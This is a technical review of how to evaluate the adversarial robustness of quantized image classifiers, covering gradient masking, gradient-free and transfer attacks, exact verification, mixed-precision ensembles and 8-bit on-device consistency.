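ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, also estimates slopes from outputs, but it tests one pixel value at a time. It runs the classifier once with the value raised by a very small number h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two results by 2h.

Suppose h is 0.0001 and a pixel value passes directly to a 2-bit activation. The rounding thresholds are 0.333 apart, so the test crosses one only about once in 1,700 cases. When it does, the activation jumps by 0.333 and the estimated slope is about 1,700. Otherwise, the estimated slope is zero. The estimates are correct on average, but no single estimate is useful. SPSA avoids much of this problem because it moves all the pixels at once and by larger amounts, so each test crosses many thresholds. It then averages the results.

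The results of Bernhard and colleagues fit this explanation well. ZOO fooled the models on every image at every bit-width when only the weights were rounded, but the models kept 56% to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the activations were rounded too.

When ZOO succeeded at 1, 2 and 3 bits, its L2 distances were small. Either it estimates the gradient better in those cases, as Bernhard and colleagues conclude, or it succeeded only on images that were easy to attack.

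The published figures allow a rough test. If images misclassified before the attack count as successes at distance zero, dividing the total distance by the number of newly fooled images gives the corrected averages below. Accuracies and shares are percentages of all CIFAR-10 images.

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ZOO | Newly fooled | ZOO distance, reported | ZOO distance, corrected | Carlini-Wagner distance, corrected |
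|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89 | 0 | 89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 88 | 73 | 15 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 88 | 76 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 87 | 83 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 79 | 56 | 23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

At 2 and 3 bits, most of ZOO's advantage disappears. The rest could easily come from the choice of images, since ZOO newly fooled the models on only a small share of them. The 2-bit figure is especially uncertain because it depends on a 4-point difference between rounded percentages. At 1 bit the gap remains large, and either explanation could account for it.

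At 4 bits, ZOO's distance was nearly three times that of Carlini-Wagner. A better gradient or easier images should have made it smaller, so this result counts against both explanations. Huge slope estimates may have moved some images much further than necessary. A tester could settle the question by comparing the two attacks' distances image by image, using only images on which both succeed.

ZOO fares no better at 8 bits. Huckelberry and colleagues reproduce these CIFAR-10 results from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto, given here as accuracy in percent:

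| Attack | What it reads | 8-bit: before | 8-bit: after | 32-bit: before | 32-bit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | confidence scores | 87.5 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 24.7 |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | confidence scores | 87.5 | 82.3 | 88.3 | 6.1 |
| Boundary Attack | label | 87.5 | 6.5 | 88.3 | 7.7 |
| GeoDA | label | 87.5 | 13.0 | 88.3 | 11.0 |

The 8-bit model looks far more robust than the 32-bit one under the two attacks that use confidence scores, but no more robust under the two that use only the label. Rounding can hide the small changes in confidence that guide ZOO and the Square Attack. If the model also rounds its scores to 8 bits before returning them, the score of a very confident prediction may not change until the label does. However, the label-only attacks could change the image by any amount, and the Boundary Attack's largest pixel change was 0.08 on the 8-bit model and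 0.01 on the 32-bit one. The larger change could mean that the 8-bit model is more robust or that the search stopped too soon.

### The Boundary Attack after a dozen iterations

The Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the model already mislabels. It makes random moves, then moves towards the original image, and keeps only positions where the label is still wrong. The attack therefore succeeds almost by definition, so only the distance between the final image and the original measures robustness.

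*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* ran it for 15 iterations on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. The paper reads the larger distances on quantized models, especially at 1 bit, as a sign of resistance to small changes. The L2 distances for its CIFAR-10 network suggest that the attack was nowhere near finished:

| Bits | Boundary Attack | Carlini-Wagner | Ratio |
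|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.39 | 0.111 | 22 |
| 16 | 2.80 | 0.112 | 25 |
| 12 | 3.13 | 0.102 | 31 |
| 8 | 2.90 | 0.155 | 19 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 0.249 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.360 | 7 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 0.822 | 3 |

Carlini-Wagner found adversarial examples 3 to 31 times closer to the original images than the Boundary Attack did. Both attacks fooled the models on nearly every image, so the gap can't be explained by one attack succeeding only on easy images. The Boundary Attack's distances hardly vary with precision and are largest at 12 bits, where rounding is almost too fine to matter, so they mostly reflect how far the attack got in 12 iterations.

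On MNIST, the same attack gave a distance of 5.51 at 32 bits and 3.24 at 16 bits. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference in training or an unfinished search than from a large loss of robustness caused by rounding to 16 bits.

The study checked its interpretation by running 1,000 iterations on the 1-bit MNIST model. The images still looked as distorted as before, while those for the 32-bit model were much cleaner after 200. This makes it less likely that the 1-bit model's images were distorted because the attack ran for too few iterations, but the comparison rests on ten pictures judged by eye. A search can also get stuck, and more iterations from the same starting point won't necessarily help.

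Attacks on the 1-bit models produced pictures that looked like pure noise for about 280 of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and 180 of 3,000 MNIST images. In every case the true class was among the model's two most probable labels. The study concludes that the attack had reached the decision boundary and couldn't move any closer to the original image.

That may be true along the path the attack took, but Carlini-Wagner found much closer adversarial examples on the same 1-bit CIFAR-10 model. Starting the Boundary Attack from those examples, or from several images of other classes, would be a better test than adding iterations to one run.

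### Transferred attacks that beat direct ones

An attack that uses a model's own gradients should work better on that model than an attack transferred from another model. If the transferred attack works better, the direct attack has missed adversarial examples it could have found.

Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM images made on a 32-bit model lowered a fully binarized model's accuracy more than FGSM run directly on the binarized model. On CIFAR-10, the transferred images left 58% accuracy and the direct attack left 66%. On SVHN, the figures were 63% and 78%. For BIM, the transferred and direct attacks left 71% and 79% on SVHN, and 64% and 66% on CIFAR-10, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. Gupta and Ajanthan also found the transferred attack stronger when they computed PGD images on a 32-bit network and applied them to binarized versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

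The direct attack was clearly stronger at 2 to 4 bits. Direct FGSM left the CIFAR-10 models with 17% to 19% accuracy, and transferred FGSM left 40% or 41%. In *AERIAL*, which tests 8-bit models that classify brain signals rather than images, direct attacks and attacks from the 32-bit model left nearly the same accuracy: 22.57% and 22.78% for models rounded after training, and 22.52% and 22.70% for models trained with rounding. The paper concludes that 8-bit rounding caused no severe masking, which seems right for these models.

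Passing the transfer check is weaker evidence of robustness when both models have the same fault. If both have very large logits, the attack computed on the 32-bit model will also be poor and won't find the adversarial examples that the direct attack missed. Rescaling the 32-bit model's logits makes the check more sensitive.

### More steps and larger limits

More attack steps should keep lowering accuracy until few adversarial examples are left to find. On Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized ResNet-18 networks, more PGD steps didn't lower accuracy further, though it was still well above zero. Trying many step sizes didn't bring it to zero either.

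Random restarts helped the attack but weren't enough. With 20 starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 17.9% on ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, and from 78.0% to 59.3% on the fully binarized VGG-16. Scaled PGD reduced accuracy to zero on both networks with a single start. A tester who saw accuracy level off after 20 starts could easily mistake the remaining accuracy for robustness.

Accuracy should also fall as the perturbation limit grows. At a limit of 0.5, an attack can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every image the same label, so its worst-case accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy well above 10% at this limit has failed.

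A network can pass this check even when its gradients are masked. When Gupta and Ajanthan increased the limit on their binarized network, they saw no sign of masking, although the other checks revealed it. They attribute the pass to the random step at the start of the attack.

### Exact verification

Attacks can show that an adversarial example exists but not that none does. An exact verifier can do both, without using gradients. It turns the network's arithmetic and the perturbation limit into one logical formula, and a solver either finds an image that the network mislabels or proves that there isn't one.

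Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner applied this to a small MNIST classifier at 6 to 10 bits in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020). They allowed changes of one or two pixel levels and compared the results with those of an iterative version of FGSM. The table converts their percentages into counts out of the 244 images for which every verification finished.

| Bits | Correct before attack | Proved robust | Attackable | Missed by iterative FGSM |
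|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 179 | 170 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 224 | 211 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 225 | 217 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 230 | 223 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 233 | 223 | 10 | 0 |
| 32 | 231 | 223 | 8 | 0 |

At 6 to 9 bits, the gradient attack missed between a quarter and a third of the images it could have made the network misclassify. It missed none at 10 or 32 bits. The counts are small, but they come from proofs, so they are direct evidence that gradient attacks can make low-precision models look more robust than they are. One weakness of the 32-bit result is that its verifier assumed the network computed with exact real numbers.

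The number of attackable images doesn't rise or fall steadily with precision. Individual images behave even less regularly. Giacobbe and colleagues found some that were safe at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and others for which lower precision was worse.

Rounding can cause this. The number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. If this is the true class's score and another class's score stays at 0.3, the label is right with one digit, wrong with two and right again with three. A proof for one precision therefore doesn't carry over to another. Verifying the 32-bit network in place of the 8-bit one gave the wrong answer for about 3% of the images.

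The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On a network with 890 neurons, the median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and 9 hours at 10 bits. On a network with 2,238 neurons, the method proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but ran out of time on every image at 7 bits and above.

Binarized networks are easier to verify because each unit only counts how many of its inputs are on. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver around this counting. It verified binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times as fast as a leading verifier handled 32-bit networks of the same design, and in most cases it proved a comparable share of images robust. Comparing these proven shares is more reliable than comparing any attack scores, though the results cover only small networks trained for robustness.

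Jia and Rinard also found that ordinary PGD training didn't make binarized networks provably robust, and they had to change how training handles the gradients. If PGD follows poor gradients, a network can learn to resist PGD while remaining vulnerable to other adversarial examples.

Verification hasn't shown whether low precision harms robustness in general. *QEBVerif* (2022) bounds how much rounding can change a network's output, and its experiments suggest that networks with fewer bits are less robust. The paper presents this as a suspicion, and its proposed explanation is that lost precision magnifies small changes in the hidden layers. Its comparison of robust and non-robust inputs used only 30 verification tasks per setting.

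### AutoAttack and the need to adapt

Many robustness tests now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs little tuning. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, the Square Attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

The difference of logits ratio is a loss that doesn't saturate as the logits grow. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and reverses the sign. For logits of 20, 0 and −5, with the first for the true class, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing all the logits by 10 also gives −2/2.5 = −0.8. The loss needs at least three classes, so it can't test a detector whose only outputs are "person" and "no person".

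Gupta and Ajanthan tested two parts of the set separately, using this loss for Auto-PGD. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of fully binarized CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.57 | 6.32 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 78.01 | 0.38 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Auto-PGD alone would have exposed the masking on VGG-16. On ResNet-18, it left 6% accuracy that scaled PGD removed. AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum test for comparing precisions, but a quantized model can still look slightly more robust under it than it is.

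AutoAttack also depends on the backward pass. If it runs on a rounded model without a straight-through estimator, the gradient is zero and only the Square Attack can make progress. The tester should run AutoAttack on a simulated model with usable gradients, then check whether the resulting images also fool the rounded model.

General guidance on evaluation is to adapt the attack to the model rather than rely on a standard set. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that a small change to the attack's loss broke a group of networks with mixed precision, which an earlier study had presented as more robust than a single 32-bit network. For quantized models, adapting the attack means at least rescaling the logits and trying more than one slope for the rounding step.

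### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first. Every model in the comparison should go through all of them, including the 32-bit baseline.

1. **Look at the gradients.** Count the images whose input gradient is exactly zero. If there are many, the backward pass lacks a straight-through estimator or the logits are too large, and the attack scores mean nothing yet.
2. **Rescale the logits.** Try several values of β and count an image as fooled if any of them works. A large drop in accuracy means that large logits were masking the gradient. If accuracy stays the same, rounded activations may still be misleading the attack.
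3. **Add steps and raise the limit.** Use several step sizes and at least ten random starts, then raise the limit to 0.5. Accuracy well above chance at that limit means the attack is broken. Accuracy near chance is only a minimum requirement.
4. **Transfer attacks from the 32-bit model.** If they beat the direct attack, the direct attack was missing adversarial examples. If they do worse, masking is less likely but still possible.
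5. **Run attacks without gradients.** Use SPSA with moves large enough to cross rounding thresholds, the Square Attack, and a label-only attack that runs until its distance stops falling. If any of them beats the gradient attacks at the same limit, the gradients were misleading. If none does, the result is inconclusive, because these attacks also fail on rounded models.
6. **Run AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner.** Count a Carlini-Wagner image only if its largest pixel change is within the limit. New errors at this stage mean that the earlier attacks were too weak.
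7. **Combine the results image by image.** Count an image as correct only if the model withstood every attack. On the CIFAR-10 models of Bernhard and colleagues, BIM alone put the binarized model 59 points ahead of the 32-bit one, and SPSA cut the lead to 16. A lead that keeps shrinking as attacks improve is probably not real. One that stays the same through all the checks is reasonable evidence of a difference in robustness.
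8. **Verify a sample if the network is small enough.** A proof settles the question for that image, limit and bit-width. If the verifier finds adversarial examples that every attack missed, the combined score is still too high.

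## Attacks made at one precision and tried at another

An attacker who can't read the weights of the quantized model in a phone can still compute adversarial images on the public 32-bit original. Bernhard and colleagues designed their transfer tests around this case. They add that a skilled attacker might guess from the phone's hardware how its maker quantized the model, then train a similar one and compute the images on that instead.

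### Counting the attacks that survive

A transfer test needs a source model, on which the tester computes the attack, and a target model, which receives the finished images.

1. Run both models on the clean images and keep those that both label correctly.
2. Attack the source model on these images, save the results, and keep the ones that fool it.
3. Run the target model on the saved images and count how many it labels correctly.

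The destruction rate is the count from line 3 divided by the number of images kept in line 2. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it to measure how many adversarial images stop working after being printed and photographed. Here, the model's precision changes instead of the image. If an attack fools the source on 900 images and the target labels 270 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 30%, and the other 70% of the attacks transferred.

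Line 1 keeps images that the target mislabels even without an attack from counting as successful transfers, and line 2 keeps images that never fooled the source from counting as failed ones. Bernhard and colleagues instead report the target's accuracy on all attacked images, so their figures include both kinds of image and need to be read with some care.

### Transfer between bit-widths on CIFAR-10

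The table gives their results for the basic iterative method (BIM) with a limit of 0.03, measured as the target's accuracy in percent. All the quantized models have rounded weights and activations. Where the source and target are the same model, the figure is for the direct attack.

| Source | 32-bit target | 4-bit target | 3-bit target | 2-bit target | 1-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7 | 26 | 38 | 32 | 64 |
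| 4-bit | 32 | 6 | 42 | 26 | 69 |
| 3-bit | 38 | 33 | 11 | 35 | 67 |
| 2-bit | 30 | 20 | 39 | 6 | 68 |
| 1-bit | 88 | 86 | 79 | 86 | 66 |

Bernhard and colleagues describe transfer as weak, which seems to understate it for the 2- to 4-bit models. BIM lowered the 32-bit source's accuracy by 82 points. The same images lowered the 4-bit model's accuracy by 62 points, the 2-bit model's by 55 and the 3-bit model's by 50, which suggests transfer rates of roughly 76%, 67% and 61%. The exact rates depend on which images each model got wrong. The 1-bit model lost only 15 points, a rate of about 18%. On SVHN, a little under half of the attacks transferred to the 2- to 4-bit models.

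Attacks made on the binarized model transfer badly to the 32-bit model, but the bottom row exaggerates how badly. The 32-bit model scored 88% on the BIM images and 89% on clean ones. However, BIM had only lowered the binarized model's own accuracy from 79% to 66%, so only about 13% of the images were new errors that could have transferred. The gradient-free attack SPSA is a better test because it cut the binarized model's accuracy to 16%. The 32-bit model still scored 81% on the SPSA images, so about an eighth of the new errors transferred.

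Attacks did not transfer best between neighbouring bit-widths. The 4-bit model kept 20% accuracy against attacks made on the 2-bit model and 33% against those made on the 3-bit model. Among the models with at least 2 bits, the 3-bit one was always the hardest target and the worst source. It's difficult to see why three bits should be special, so this may be a quirk of one training run.

### The role of kappa

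The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the source model's decision boundary, and the target model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. If the target's margin on the finished image is 0.05 higher than the source's, the target still labels the image correctly. Setting κ to 0.5 allows for that difference but requires a larger change to the image.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured how κ affects transfer between 32-bit CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Between ResNet18 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 3.9% of attacks transferred with κ = 0, at an average distance of 0.18, and 82.9% transferred with κ = 30, at an average distance of 0.99. Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, the rate with κ = 0 was between 1% and 6%. A tester who leaves κ at zero will therefore find almost no transfer between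 any two separately trained models, and could easily attribute this to quantization.

Bernhard and colleagues tried values of κ from 5 to 25 and kept the best result for each source. Accuracy is in percent, and all attacks come from the 32-bit model.

| Target | CIFAR-10: BIM | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner | SVHN: BIM | SVHN: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 26 | 32 | 53 | 23 |
| 3-bit | 38 | 41 | 55 | 27 |
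| 2-bit | 32 | 38 | 54 | 26 |
| 1-bit | 64 | 64 | 71 | 59 |

Carlini-Wagner looks much stronger on SVHN, but it had no limit on the change to each pixel. The largest pixel change in each successful SVHN image averaged 0.10 to 0.11, more than three times BIM's limit. Attacks made on the binarized model transferred poorly, even when the changes were very visible. The 32-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 77% accuracy against them, and the images that fooled it had an average L2 distance of 1.95 from the originals.

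The effect of κ depends on the size of the logits. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet18 with Adam instead of SGD, κ = 30 required a distance of only 0.27, and 25% of the attacks transferred. The Adam networks probably had larger logits. It makes more sense to compare sources at the same distance than at the same κ.

Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, used five attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack. They noticed that Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack worked well when applied directly to quantized networks, which led to the follow-up, *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*.

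### Erased changes and perpendicular gradients

One of Bernhard and colleagues' two explanations for why attacks fail to transfer is that the target model's rounding erases the change. For example, if the margin is 1.3 − 3a, where a is an activation, an attack that raises a from 0.40 to 0.46 lowers the 32-bit model's margin from 0.10 to −0.08, so that model mislabels the image. A 2-bit model rounds both values to 0.333 and keeps a margin of 0.30. Rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses a rounding threshold, as it can with direct attacks.

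The losses at 2 to 4 bits can't be mainly due to activation rounding erasing the attack's changes. When only the target's weights were rounded, BIM images from the 32-bit model left 33%, 29% and 27% accuracy at 2, 3 and 4 bits, compared with 32%, 38% and 26% when the activations were rounded too. At 1 bit, accuracy was 28% with only the weights rounded and 64% with both rounded, so binarized activations probably do block many transfers. Rounded weights can also cancel a change, as Bernhard and colleagues suggest, but a weight rounded away from zero enlarges it.

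The evidence of erasure is better at 8 bits. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested attacks made on 32-bit models against 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions. As the perturbation from projected gradient descent (PGD) grew, the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit models fell smoothly, while the 8-bit model's accuracy fell in steps and only after the perturbation had passed a threshold. Erasure would produce this pattern, although the rounding could be happening in the input image rather than in the activations. The results also depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

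The other explanation is that the two models' gradients point in different directions. If the source has weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and the target has weights (1, 1, 2, 1), the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors is 0.12, so they are nearly perpendicular. An FGSM step of size ε computed on the source lowers the source's margin by 6ε but the target's by only ε. A step computed on the target would lower the target's margin by 5ε.

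Bernhard and colleagues found cosines close to zero between their models at different bit-widths. The cosines were closest to zero for pairs that included the fully binarized model, which fits the poor transfer to and from it. But a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.1 would mean that the models share something. At a cosine of 0.1, a transferred step has roughly a tenth of the effect of a direct one, which is enough for images that need less than a tenth of the allowed change. Most BIM attacks transferred between the models with 2 or more bits, despite the low cosines.

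The cosines also don't show whether precision causes the gradients to differ. Each model was trained separately, and two training runs at the same precision would produce different gradients too.

### Two full-precision models as the control

A tester can measure the effect of separate training by transferring attacks between two 32-bit networks trained with different random seeds. Bernhard and colleagues did not report results for such a pair, but Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten networks of each type and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 8 pixel levels (about 0.03). The table gives the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that transferred to a network trained with another seed.

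| Network | Trained with SGD | Trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9 | 98.2 |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 83.0 | 49.1 |
| VGG11 | 58.6 | 51.8 |

Bernhard and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network with batch normalization using Adam, so the 49.1% is the closest match. Their transfer rates at 2 to 4 bits, estimated at 61% to 76%, are higher. The comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differ. Still, separate training alone could explain the whole loss at these bit-widths, though probably not the 18% at 1 bit.

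Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that the random seed has no significant effect on transfer, because the rate varied little from one pair of seeds to the next. But every pair had different seeds, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the seed. Of the attacks that succeeded on the source model, between 2% and 51% failed on a model with a different seed.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other when neither model is quantized. With κ = 30, 88% of Carlini-Wagner attacks transferred from ResNet18 networks trained with SGD to those trained with Adam, but only 15% transferred in the other direction. So when attacks transfer to a quantized model but not back, this is weak evidence that quantization causes the difference.

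The same researchers also transferred attacks between networks with rounded weights or activations. The results varied so much with the dataset and architecture that the researchers made no general recommendation. Rounding the input pixels to 1 or 2 bits had a much clearer effect, sharply reducing transfer to models that used it.

A tester can distinguish the effect of separate training from the effect of rounding by using two 32-bit networks, A and B, and a rounded copy of each. The tester computes attacks on A, then tries them on A's rounded copy, on B, and on B's rounded copy. The attacks' success rate on B shows the effect of separate training, and any further drop on B's rounded copy comes from rounding.

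### Rounding one trained network

Several studies avoid the problem of separate training by starting with one trained network. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, found that adversarial images still transferred between uncompressed networks and their pruned or quantized versions. Their quantized models used at least 4 bits for weights and activations. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey that appears to describe the same work, adds that success depended heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack, and that more compression made transfer only marginally harder.

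Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, rounded small networks to 8 bits without retraining, which lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.03%. They made the adversarial images with a verifier that searches systematically through changes of a fixed size to individual pixel values. The table gives the percentage of these images that also fooled the 8-bit copy when the changes to one image could total up to 10.

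| Size of each change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 60 | 52 |
| 1/16 | 88 | 59 |
| 1/4 | 97 | 77 |
| 1 | 99 | 90 |

Duncan and colleagues suggest that quantization filters out subtle noise and could serve as a defence. A simpler explanation is that an attack searching in tiny steps finds images barely past the decision boundary. If rounding is equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of those images would stop fooling the classifier, which is close to the 48% destroyed on CIFAR-10. An attacker could avoid most of this loss by pushing images slightly further past the boundary, as Carlini-Wagner does with a larger κ. Allowing twice the total change hardly altered the CIFAR-10 result, probably because the search still stopped near the boundary.

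The 8-bit copies showed few new weaknesses. They correctly labelled every tested variation of 98.6% to 99.7% of the images for which the verifier found no adversarial example against the 32-bit network.

Attacks made on 8-bit models can transfer to the 32-bit originals less often when the networks are larger. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, ran PGD on 8-bit versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, using ImageNet photographs with changes limited to 8 pixel levels. The attack fooled the 8-bit models on over 98% of images, but on 30% to 51% of images it fooled the 8-bit model and not the original. The 8-bit models had been trained for two more rounds with rounding in place. Training them longer made them disagree more with the originals without making them more accurate, so the retraining probably accounts for some of the failed transfers.

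### Attacks that fool only the quantized copy

Hao and colleagues point out that a company may run thousands of adapted versions of a model on different devices and use only the 32-bit original for checking and debugging. An image that fools a phone but not the original would be hard to trace. On clean images, their 8-bit models disagreed with the originals on 6% to 8% of labels, although overall accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points. Their attack, DIVA, deliberately looks for such disagreements by maximizing

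p_original(y) − c·p_quantized(y)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the true class y, and c is normally 1. If the original gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and the quantized copy gives it 0.2, the value is 0.6. DIVA increases this value with the same small, clipped steps as PGD.

With access to both models, DIVA fooled the 8-bit copy and left the original correct on 92% to 97% of images. Overall, it fooled the copy on 95% to 97% of images, slightly fewer than PGD's 98% to 99%. In one example, the 8-bit ResNet50 classified a pineapple as a cairn with 79% confidence, while the original still classified it as a pineapple with 76% confidence.

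An attacker who has only the quantized model can train a 32-bit stand-in to imitate it. DIVA succeeded on 71% to 96% of images with this stand-in, and on 30% to 77% with stand-ins for both models. On a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, DIVA with c = 5 succeeded on only 13% of images, compared with 10.5% for PGD.

A low transfer rate between two precisions doesn't guarantee that the quantized model is safe, because an attacker can choose images that don't transfer. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) instead describes a method that uses quantization when generating images to make them transfer better to other models.

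### A vote between precisions

If an attack on one model often fails on others, a group of models might catch it. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM images that fooled their 32-bit CIFAR-10 model fooled all four fully quantized models in only 31% of cases. They then combined the 32-bit model with the four quantized ones in a system that gives a label only if enough models agree on it, and otherwise gives no answer. They required four of the five to agree on CIFAR-10 and all five on SVHN.

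Their main score, defence accuracy, counts refusals and correct answers together. The results look less favourable when the two are separated. The attacks in the table were made on the 32-bit model. The figures are percentages of all images, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Data | Attack | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 13 | 78 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 35 | 9 | 56 |
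| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | SPSA | 32 | 9 | 59 |
| SVHN | none | 13 | 85 | 2 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 85 | 0 | 16 |
| SVHN | SPSA | 78 | 2 | 20 |

The 32-bit model alone correctly labels 89% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 96% of clean SVHN images, and the vote lowers both figures by 11 points, a large loss. On SVHN the vote stops most attacks, but almost entirely by giving no answer. This may be acceptable for a door lock that can ask for a PIN, but not for a system that has to act on every image. An attacker who only wants to prevent an answer would usually succeed.

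On CIFAR-10, the binarized model alone would have done better against these attacks than the vote. It labelled 64% of the transferred BIM images correctly and 36% wrongly, while the vote labelled 9% correctly and 56% wrongly. Four votes are enough to decide a label, so the other models can outvote the binarized one, which most attacks fail to fool. On clean images, the binarized model gets about as many right as the vote but more wrong, because it never refuses to label an image.

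### When the attacker knows the ensemble

All of these attacks targeted a single member of the group. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the target device implements the model. The attacker can then look for a change that fools several members at once. An adapted attack broke a different group of mixed-precision networks.

The usual way to attack a group of models is to average their gradients, but one model with large gradients can dominate the average. If three models' loss gradients for one pixel are 10, −1 and −1, the average is positive, so the attack raises the pixel's value, which helps against only one of the models. Ravikumar and colleagues average the signs instead. The signs are 1, −1 and −1, so the attack lowers the value, which helps against two of the three. This method takes no more computation and succeeded up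 to 1.56 times as often as averaging the gradients. The advantage was largest at small perturbation limits and had mostly disappeared at a limit of 0.03.

They then built ensembles from models between which attacks rarely transferred. One of the best combined a 32-bit network with two networks that round input pixels to 1 bit and 2 bits. With perturbations limited to 0.01, it was 8.4 times as robust as the 32-bit network alone but only 1.3 times as robust as the network with 1-bit input. Most of the gain therefore came from the coarse input, which can erase such small changes by itself, rather than from voting. The ensemble's main advantage over the 1-bit-input network was higher accuracy on clean images, since that network scored only 78% on them.

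A fair test of a mixed-precision ensemble has to attack the complete voting rule. For the CIFAR-10 system of Bernhard and colleagues, this means making at least four of the five models predict the same wrong label. Causing a refusal is easier, because only two models need to disagree with the other three.

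## Testing eight-bit models on the device

A tester can read gradients and logits from a simulated model. The deployed model is an integer program on a small chip. It has no backward pass and often returns only a label, and its arithmetic can differ slightly from the simulation's. A robustness score from the simulation applies to the deployed model only if both label images the same way. They are most likely to disagree on attacked images, because many of those lie close to a decision boundary.

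### Comparing labels on clean images

The first check is to run the same unmodified images through the simulation and the device and count how often the labels match. Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file with fixed quantization step sizes on several processors in *Is INT8 Portable?*. Two processors that used the same kernel (the routine that does a layer's arithmetic) gave the same label for all 1,000 images, while pairs with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. The 32-bit version gave identical labels on every pair. Most of the disagreement between 8-bit runs did not show up in accuracy. A GPU and a CPU scored 76.2% and 75.0% but disagreed on 39 images.

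The check can also expose failures that produce no error message. One Qualcomm chip did not use the step sizes in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantizing the model with the vendor's tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%.

Other devices produce exactly matching outputs. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran two 8-bit ImageNet classifiers on two ARM processors that use different instructions for integer multiplication, and every output on 500 images was identical to the last bit. But Shin found 35 disagreements in 1,000 between two ARM processors. The studies used different software and models, so a tester can't predict from the processor family alone whether outputs will match.

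The 8-bit classifiers of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra disagreed with their 32-bit versions on 8.0% and 6.8% of images. A good simulation should match the device much more closely than that, or it has little advantage over the 32-bit model. Even if the simulation and the device agree on all of 1,000 images, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 0.4%. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the labels changed mostly on images where the 32-bit model had low confidence. Agreement on clean images therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on attacked ones, and the tester still has to run the attacked images on the device.

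### Why the simulation and the device disagree

Differences often arise when a layer rescales its 32-bit sum to 8 bits. Suppose the sum is 1,000 and the rescaling factor is 0.0125, so their product is 12.5. A program that rounds halves to the nearest even number returns 12, and one that rounds them away from zero returns 13. A chip that stores the factor less precisely, as 0.0124, gets 12.4 and also returns 12. Later layers can turn this one-step difference into a different label if the top two logits are close.

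*QFT* (2022) argues that a simulator should model these rescaling factors explicitly. Making every step size a power of two should in theory help, because rescaling then becomes a shift of binary digits. When Shin tried this on two processors, agreement fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how the step sizes were rounded. The coarser step sizes had increased the differences between the kernels.

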